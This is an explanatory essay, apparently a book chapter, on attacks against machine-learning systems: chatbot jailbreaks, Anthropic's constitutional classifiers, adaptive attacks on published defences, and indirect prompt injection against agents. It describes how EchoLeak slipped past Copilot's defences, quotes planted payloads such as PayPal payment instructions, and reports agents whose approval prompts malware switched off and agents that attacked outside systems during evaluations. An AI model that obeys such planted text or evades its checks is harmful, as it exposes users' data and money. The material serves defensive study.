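If attackers prefer simple methods, a company may do better to change the system around its model than to make the model robust, meaning hard to fool with adversarial examples. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when each choice pays. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust one gives up, and p, as before, the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors are equally costly, the robust model is better when

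p × A > z.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points.

This is the earlier break-even rule for an ideal defence. A real defence lets some attacks through, so attacks have to be more common before it is worthwhile. The formula also leaves out the computing needed for training, which Raff and colleagues note can be 100 to more than 1,000 times greater for a robust model.

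Raff and colleagues looked for a cheaper remedy for each of eight attacks, mostly from ATLAS. For the tax fraud, they proposed fingerprints or, preferably, registration in person, after which each user would sign invoices with a cryptographic key. A stolen photograph would then be useless, however realistic the video made from it. The security case is convincing, but the proposal gives up much of the convenience of checking faces by phone, and they accept that such measures can cause users trouble.

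They do favour a robust model in the Cylance case. An antivirus company has to put its product on customers' computers, where an attacker can take it apart, so it can't limit queries or keep the model private. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. They expect the risk to grow even for everyone else, because once a company has closed the easier ways in, the model itself becomes the easiest target left, much as better antivirus software on Windows was expected to push criminals towards Macs.

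The weak point of their argument is how they chose p. They set it to roughly zero for several kinds of attack in their table, based on their own judgement and partly on having found few reports of real incidents.

### Attacks that nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether few reports mean few attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In 2020 the consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of all cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models, but there is nothing close to that share in the public record.

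How much this tells us depends on how often successful attacks become known. Suppose that sophisticated attackers succeeded 500 times in a year, and that each success had one chance in 1,000 of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 61%, so the absence of reports would tell us very little. If each success had one chance in 20 of becoming public, that chance would fall to less than one in a billion.

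Some kinds of attack are much more likely to be discovered than others. Fraud leaves money missing, and someone eventually looks for it, though the discovery may have nothing to do with the model. In the Shanghai case, Yuan reported, prosecutors came across the forged faces while investigating the false invoices. The fraudsters had been at work since 2018, and the face check had recorded each forged video as a successful identification. A malicious file that an antivirus program accepts may cause no visible harm for months, and afterwards the victim has little reason to investigate why the program accepted it. Companies that discover an attack may prefer not to disclose it.

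The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against large frauds that rely on gradient methods, but only weak evidence against malware that does. Hidden attacks are possible, though that doesn't show that there are any. Nor is the absence of reports evidence that a sophisticated attack would fail, because criminals who can evade a detector by blurring a logo have had no reason to try anything harder. That could change if detectors could handle blurred logos.

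Raff and colleagues recommend that a company check a random sample of its system's decisions by hand, which puts a probable upper limit on p. If reviewers examine 300 decisions and find no attack, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of the total. This works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack. Someone watching the Shanghai videos would have seen the right face blinking and nodding on request, and would have had to telephone the person to discover the fraud.

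Public cases from 2025 and 2026 still involve methods that bypass the model. In Wenzhou, security cameras recorded local government employees wearing printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). In December 2025 MITRE added a case to ATLAS in which testers used much the same method as the tax fraudsters in 2018, combining face-swapping software with a fake camera to pass a remote identity check. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the testers worked for iProov, which sells biometric checks and so has an interest in publicising the danger.

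The software has improved since then, but some fraudsters still steal little with it. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. By swapping faces, he got into 23 accounts on a financial platform, or one for every 85,000 people in his files. He stole 15,996 yuan in all, about 700 yuan per account, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. At half a yuan per person, the data would have cost him 975,000 yuan, so he must have either paid far less or lost a lot of money.

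Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reported in August 2026 that a Chinese student had taken about 50,000 yuan from other people's bank cards in four months. He had bought a program made to pass one payment platform's face check and found accomplices by advertising in chat groups. He also needed his victims' payment authentication codes, which he got from illegal chat groups along with their names, phone numbers and photographs.

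## Chatbots and their safety training since 2022

People who attack a chatbot usually want an answer from the model itself, whereas spammers and invoice fraudsters wanted to get past a model to something else, such as an inbox. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people soon used it or its competitors. These products run on large language models, which are networks that learn to continue text and can therefore attempt almost any written task. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a method a user finds to get around such a refusal.

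An attacker needs only an account with the chatbot, not stolen photographs or a copy of the software. Everyone shares one model, so a jailbreak that works for one person will usually work for others. The answers have to be good for the attack to be worthwhile. A jailbroken chatbot is useful to a poisoner if its instructions are correct and tell him something he didn't know. Read as a claim about accuracy, the claim about weak AI fit spam filters poorly, but it fits chatbots much better, at least for attackers who intend to act on the answer.

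### Who tries to get round a refusal

Many people jailbreak chatbots only to see whether they can. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that successful attacks often appear on social media, and more than 500 people entered their online contest. Users were already sharing jailbreaks in 2023, when, like the users who fooled Not Hotdog, they had little to gain because the system could not yet do much for them. The best models late that year completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

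Other users want a particular answer that the developer forbids. Developers also block requests that are probably innocent, so some of these users have harmless reasons. A security engineer who wants to test her own company's software may get the same refusal as a criminal who wants to break into it.

Most of the evidence about criminals comes from the developers. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group broke into a few of the targets, and had passed its requests off as legitimate security testing. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the groups it had banned were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods. Such reports cover only the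 people a company caught and chose to write about, so they can't show how common misuse is.

There is more public evidence of motives for misusing chatbots in biology than of actual misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. It gives no example of a weapons programme that has used a chatbot.

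### Why refusals are hard to test

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, some of it about poisons and hacking. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, which include refusals of dangerous requests. This makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the examples, but it doesn't remove the knowledge from the weights. To jailbreak the model, an attacker looks for a request that differs from the examples, perhaps one that hides its purpose in a story or is spread over a long conversation. Developers add jailbreaks to the training, much as they added altered photographs in adversarial training, but they can add only those that somebody has found.

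Rando and colleagues argue that such problems, including jailbreaks, are less clearly defined than the older ones about images, and harder to solve and evaluate. They gave their paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, when they published it at a conference in 2026. In the standard test on photographs, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 and succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. Chatbots have no equivalent limit on what the attacker may change, and no equivalent criterion for success.

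Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Early researchers searched replies for certain phrases, and later ones asked a second language model to judge them. These judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contains nothing dangerous. They can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If the defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the filter will block almost everything the judge would have marked as harmful, and both will miss the same harmful replies.

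The limit on how much an attacker may change the input disappears too. It made sense for photographs because the right label depends on the picture. If someone replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whatever the user typed to get them, so a tester has no reason to exclude any input.

Automatic attacks also work less well on text than on images. The best-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, according to Nasr and colleagues, or 256,000 queries to find a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people do better by trial and error. Madry's defence for images depended on a fast, strong attack that a program could run during training, and chatbot developers don't have one. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so when a jailbreak stops working, outside researchers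 may not be able to tell whether the cause is a new model, a new filter or a rule against that one jailbreak.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a chatbot could never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that a user can split the request into questions that each look innocent. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think that protection against the best attacks has barely improved.

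### Classifiers on both sides of the model

Because refusal training is unreliable, developers also use separate models to check the chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

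A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and rephrase them, or disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. Developers train the classifiers on these examples and a large stock of harmless text. To cover a new danger, they rewrite the list and generate new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

One classifier checks the user's input. The other checks the reply as the chatbot produces it, because users expect to see words appear at once. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. During training it minimises

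λ × (loss for predicting the text) + loss(y, p₁) + loss(y, p₂) + … + loss(y, p_T),

where T is the length of the reply in tokens, y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_k is the estimate after k tokens. The first term helps the classifier keep its general grasp of language, and λ sets how much that matters. The others penalise it for every token at which it hasn't yet reached the right verdict, so it learns to recognise a dangerous answer early.

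Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, though the figure could be as low as 3,200. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but an error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the response.

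That prototype refused far too many ordinary requests for Anthropic to release it. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which needed 23.7% more computing than the chatbot alone and refused only 0.38 percentage points more of real users' traffic. It stopped over 95% of the automated attacks they tested it with, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so the paper doesn't show that the practical version would have withstood them.

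The break-even rule from image classifiers shows why developers might accept the drawbacks. With Δc = 0.38 points and Δa = 81 points, and all errors equally harmful, the chatbot classifiers are worth having if more than about one request in 214 is an attack. If helping one attacker is 10,000 times as bad as refusing one innocent user, the threshold falls to about one in two million. The multiplier is invented, but a large difference in harm may explain why companies reserve their strongest classifiers for weapons and hacking and leave milder forbidden content to refusal training.

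### Cheaper and harder to fool

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two weaknesses in the first design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the chatbot to phrase its answer in terms that a classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. Such disguises can also make the chatbot less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A jailbreak may therefore produce an answer too poor to use, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

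The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the question. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the older design in 695,000 queries, and two in the new one in 226,000. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, with roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer, so this difference alone is weak evidence of improvement. The time needed to find universal jailbreaks is more persuasive. Four for the older system took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one for the new system took 100.

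The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes the most suspicious tenth or so to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable from the small classifier because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

They then replaced the small classifier with a "linear probe". While a chatbot produces text, it calculates thousands of internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, the same kind of sum that spam filters used in 2002. This takes almost no extra computation, because the chatbot has already calculated the numbers. A single odd token could push the sum too high, so during training the probe averages its score over several neighbouring tokens.

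The final system used a probe for the first check and a probe combined with a separate classifier for the second. It used one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, which is less than 1% extra computing if the 23.7% for the original design is a fair guide. It flagged 500 in every million exchanges in real traffic, where the original had refused about 3,800. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight target questions as fully as an unprotected model would.

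According to a footnote, the cascade without probes had also passed its bounty test, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The result of a bounty test depends on the participants' skill and how much time they are willing to spend.

### What determined attackers can do

Most published defences do much worse. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Their inventors had reported that attacks on most of them almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

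Adaptive attacks beat Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains models on known attacks, every time. Against another defence of this kind, they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a previously reported rate of 2%. They also got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a selection of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks or with weak automated attacks, repeating a mistake from earlier image research.

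Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, and their automated search had access to each filter's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and say they did not study how hard it was. At least three of the four filters were small models, much less elaborate than Anthropic's. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer among several, since filters stop careless attackers.

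The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its staff attack models and times how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known trick still worked. The second took over seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a beginner would need far longer.

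AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so it agrees with Nasr and colleagues that determined experts get through. C, the effort an attempt takes, has changed, but s, the chance that a persistent expert succeeds, is still close to 1. Seven hours may be enough to discourage someone who is merely curious, but it is not much for a government.

The comparison also covers biology, one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent models, and that even well-defended models were often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company has put into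 its defences.

Such investment does little to protect open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away and run the model without the classifiers, and the developer can't correct a copy already on someone else's computer.

### Watching accounts and buying jailbreaks

A company that runs the model on its own computers can also watch who is attacking it. Cunningham and colleagues' testers needed about 53,000 queries to find each serious flaw in the older system, and over 110,000 in the newer designs. Someone who sends that many requests about nerve agents from ordinary accounts gives the company many chances to notice and close the accounts. Facebook's first layers of defence against spam worked on the same principle. Monitoring won't stop an attacker who learns a finished jailbreak from someone else and uses it once.

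Monitoring chatbots for attacks can reduce users' privacy. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping users' data for 30 days to help it detect new attacks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Paying users of earlier models had been able to opt out, as some regulated industries require. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention among the customer complaints that the next version was meant to address.

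Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that made the model less useful to anyone it detected building a competing AI, without telling them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's apology for using invisible safeguards. The company explained that attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be stronger and will block more innocent requests. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard to release the model sooner with few false alarms.

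Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, which gives people who enjoy jailbreaking a reason to tell the developer first. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic had Fable 5 tested for more than 1,000 hours before release, partly through a bounty, and the testers found no universal jailbreak.

### Stronger safeguards for stronger models

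Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5 in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strict classifiers for biology, chemistry and hacking. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and only approved organisations can use it. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its models for hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

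Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then usually reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5 the margin was wider than for any earlier model, and in biology it covered almost the whole subject.

The margin didn't stop researchers at Amazon from getting Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The American government learned of this three days after the model's release and imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, and Fable stayed offline for nearly three weeks. A new classifier blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time,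 but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it was right to compare models, because a criminal gains from a jailbreak only what he couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others can find them. In the attacker's calculation, the first two describe G and the last two describe C.

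Developers then began to narrow the restrictions. In August, a retrained classifier led Fable 5 to pass about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Professional work in fields such as virology remained blocked, because the same knowledge can be used to make both vaccines and weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current pair of models on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are equally robust. Fable 5.2 still refuses to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems.

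The same article reports that Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Judging by this test, a criminal who jailbroke Opus would have most of Mythos's ability to find flaws, so strict restrictions on hacking in the best model achieve little unless the next best has them too.

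AISI argues that safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders time to prepare. It estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that this is why it gave Mythos to organisations that maintain important software. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 did about twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of how many flaws a model finds.

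## AI agents that read untrusted text

An attacker who hijacks another person's agent gains more than the answer they would get from jailbreaking a chatbot. They can use whatever that person has connected to the agent, which by 2026 may include a mailbox, company files, program code and a payment account. Agents also spend much of their time reading text that strangers wrote, such as incoming mail and web pages. An attacker who can put an instruction into that text doesn't need a stolen password or an account with the agent's developer.

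Users usually carry out chatbot jailbreaks themselves, but they are the victims when someone hijacks their agent. The model's knowledge also matters less in a hijacking, since even a mediocre agent can forward a confidential email. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a survey by the security company Forcepoint, Sewani rates an assistant that can only summarise web pages as low risk and one that can send email, run commands or make payments as a valuable target.

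### How a stranger's text becomes a command

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack works roughly like this:

1. The program that runs the agent joins the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into one text and passes it to the model.
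2. The model replies with a request to read the inbox. The program fetches the messages and adds them to the end of the text.
3. One message looks like marketing. It contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.
4. The model works out what to write next from the whole text, including that instruction. If it follows the instruction, it asks the program to mark the deadline email as read. The program does so, because the user has given the agent access to the mailbox.
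5. The model writes an ordinary-looking summary, and the user misses the deadline.

A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data because it receives both as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the user's words more weight than the text of an email it reads. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the email. Programmers can protect a database by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that nobody can check ordinary language this strictly, because it has no fixed structure.

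Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they find. If a user says "do what the plumber's email asks", the email is both data and instructions. Coding agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, in which programmers explain how to work on a project. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes one that the firm Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but told the agent to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did real damage, then reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers thought neither company had anything to fix, because both agents were doing what their developers intended.

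*Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a request that AI agents not follow the malicious examples below it. The request is harmless, but it relies on the same weakness as the examples, because it works only if an agent follows instructions it reads on a web page.

### EchoLeak

The best-known demonstration against a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024.

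The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the email could discuss a subject such as staff leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it when the employee next asked about that subject. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The employee's software tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, which sent the address and the information in it to the attacker.

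Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier screened for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by phrasing theirs as a request to the employee and never mentioning AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. The software also blocked images from unfamiliar sites, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the image for it. In the email, the researchers also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken picture.

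Copilot could read whatever the employee using it could, including internal files, messages and earlier conversations with the assistant. An attacker would therefore learn much more from a finance director's Copilot than from a trainee's.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It did affect a real product, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. Microsoft's statement is probably better evidence than the usual absence of reports, because the stolen data would have passed through one of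 its own services, where it could look for traces.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, wrote that attacks similar to the one on Copilot had already worked on about a dozen products. In a later demonstration called ShadowLeak, an email with invisible instructions got ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, an employer monitoring its own network might not have detected the theft.

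### Instructions on the open web

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak show what is possible. Evidence of what attackers actually do comes from attempts, in which someone plants instructions as part of a real attack, and from losses, in which an agent follows those instructions and someone is harmed.

In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched for prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. A program picked out pages with typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most pages with these phrases were articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, or came from businesses that wanted AI assistants to recommend them. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one directed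 agents to a page that never finishes loading.

A small number tried to steal data or delete files. Google considered them crude and found few signs of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Several looked like experiments by website owners.

Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the numbers could be small, such as a rise from 25 pages to 33. If the figure compares raw counts, part of the rise could come from differences in snapshot size, since a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion.

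Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Google's method, which searched Common Crawl for the usual injection phrases, would have missed the best attacks. EchoLeak's attack avoided those phrases and arrived by email, which Common Crawl doesn't contain. The scan is good evidence that injections on public pages were mostly crude, but it provides little evidence about attacks on specific companies.

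Forcepoint's ten examples came from live websites. One gave an agent a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the payment. Another tried to steer agents to a donation page. Sewani takes the detail of the PayPal instructions as a sign that their author meant them to work immediately. He may be right, but an exact amount is weak evidence because it is so easy to type. Other examples asked for a poem about corn or for the word "cows" throughout the summary. One demanded a secret key and also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Sewani identifies no victim, and the payment instructions are at most attempts.

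Sewani thought that similar wording on several sites pointed to organised tools, but people could also have copied it from the many articles that quote such phrases.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a more carefully planned attempt. The attacker built a website for a fake programming library and filled it with search terms, so that a coding agent looking for help with an error might find it. Hidden text told the agent to fix the error by buying a $3 licence. The visible page made the same offer to people. Zscaler connected the site to ten projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and each project led to a similar site.

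A Zscaler researcher told SC Media (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*) that the low price was probably deliberate, since a payment of $1 to $5 would not trigger a fraud alert and would stay within most agents' spending limits. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received only payments larger than the page requested, so nobody has traced a loss to the injection.

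In December 2025 Unit 42 found a page selling supposedly military sunglasses that contained hidden text telling a company's AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no case in which this had worked on a real ad-review system. Like a spammer in 2003, the seller was trying to get an advertisement past an automated check, and hiding text from human readers was already an old trick.

### Tools for sale and the first losses

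By the summer of 2026 criminals could rent software for writing prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month, that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. An invitation may appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will then read it. A virus scanner did not flag one of the PDFs, whose only harmful content was a sentence. That sentence was in a part of the file that an agent might never read, so the tool may not work as advertised.

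These tools are evidence that attackers are preparing, but customers would need a fair number of victims to recover the price. When Zscaler tested an agent that could make payments, 4 of 26 models paid the $3 fee. If real agents paid as often, someone running a page that charged this fee would need 50 payments, or about 325 visits from agents able to pay, to cover the $150 monthly price. Real agents usually have spending limits, which Zscaler left out of its test, and few people would knowingly let an agent buy things without asking them.

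Proofpoint suspects most criminals see no reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. But interest is growing. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), the security firm Bitsight found that mentions of agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, rose by 67% on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. Jailbreaking was still the most popular AI topic there.

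Attackers also plant instructions in the tools that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes an Ox Security study of 542,207 pieces of freely available software. Of the MCP tools that the study flagged as suspicious, 22% contained injected instructions or misleading descriptions meant to manipulate an agent. The figure was 26% for flagged "skills", which are files that teach an agent how to do a task. Both percentages are shares of the flagged items only, so they don't measure how common malicious tools are overall.

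The clearest large loss came in August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool. The malware looked for coding agents on each victim's computer, switched off their requests for approval, and told them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to ITmedia's *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？*, which summarises an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, the attack exposed thousands of secrets belonging to hundreds of organisations. The attackers did not need indirect injection, because their malware was already running on the computer and could instruct the agents directly. They used the agents instead of writing their own search program, although some agents refused.

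ITmedia also describes a demonstration, called AgentJacking, that reached agents at more than 100 real companies. Researchers sent fake error reports to Sentry, a service that collects errors from customers' software. When a company's coding agent read a fake report, it followed the report's advice to install a diagnostic package. The package only contacted the researchers' server, but a criminal's package could have stolen passwords. Sentry blocked one pattern and decided against a broader fix.

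Kaspersky found few confirmed cases of indirect injection succeeding outside such tests. In some better-known incidents of 2026, listed by SC Media, agents attacked outside systems during evaluations although nobody had hijacked them.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a legitimate company, turned out to be injecting instructions into its customers' agents. A developer was using its official command-line tool through an agent when ordinary requests began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of the error messages contained about 7,000 characters of English addressed to the agent, with requests for the user's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, the agent's model, and the instructions it was working under.

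The developer checked that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers. The messages appeared only in response to requests labelled as coming from the official tool. Another forum user could not reproduce them.

Alibaba Cloud said that a high rate of automated requests had triggered an anti-abuse measure meant to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary use. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. This does not fully explain why the developer received the text even after a single request, though his account might have been flagged for earlier heavy use.

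The attempt caused no known loss, because the developer provided nothing and there is no evidence that any other user's agent provided anything. The dangerous text came from a supplier the customer was paying, through that supplier's own software, whereas most advice about injection assumes it comes from a stranger.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, so many defences limit the harm it can do if it follows them. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The EchoLeak attack on Copilot needed all three. If Copilot had been unable to load outside images, the same email could still have affected Copilot's output, but the attacker couldn't have used an image to steal data.

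Removing one of the three protects secrets, but an agent can still delete files or buy a fake licence. In October 2025 Meta proposed a broader version, the "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three.

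Meta's rule limits what an email assistant can do, because the assistant reads strangers' messages and has access to private ones. It may summarise the inbox by itself, but it may not send a reply. If developers instead let it read only colleagues' messages, it would be useless for customer service. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations, and they acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

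Another suggested defence is to put labels around outside text and tell the model never to obey anything between them. But attackers can write their own labels, since these are also just text. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that imitated such formatting were among those that transferred best between models, succeeding around 30% of the time.

A stronger kind of separation keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that does this, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, for example "find the address in Bob's last email, then send him the report". A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the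 data against fixed rules before anything leaves the system. An injected instruction can't add a step, because the program is written before the second model reads the email.

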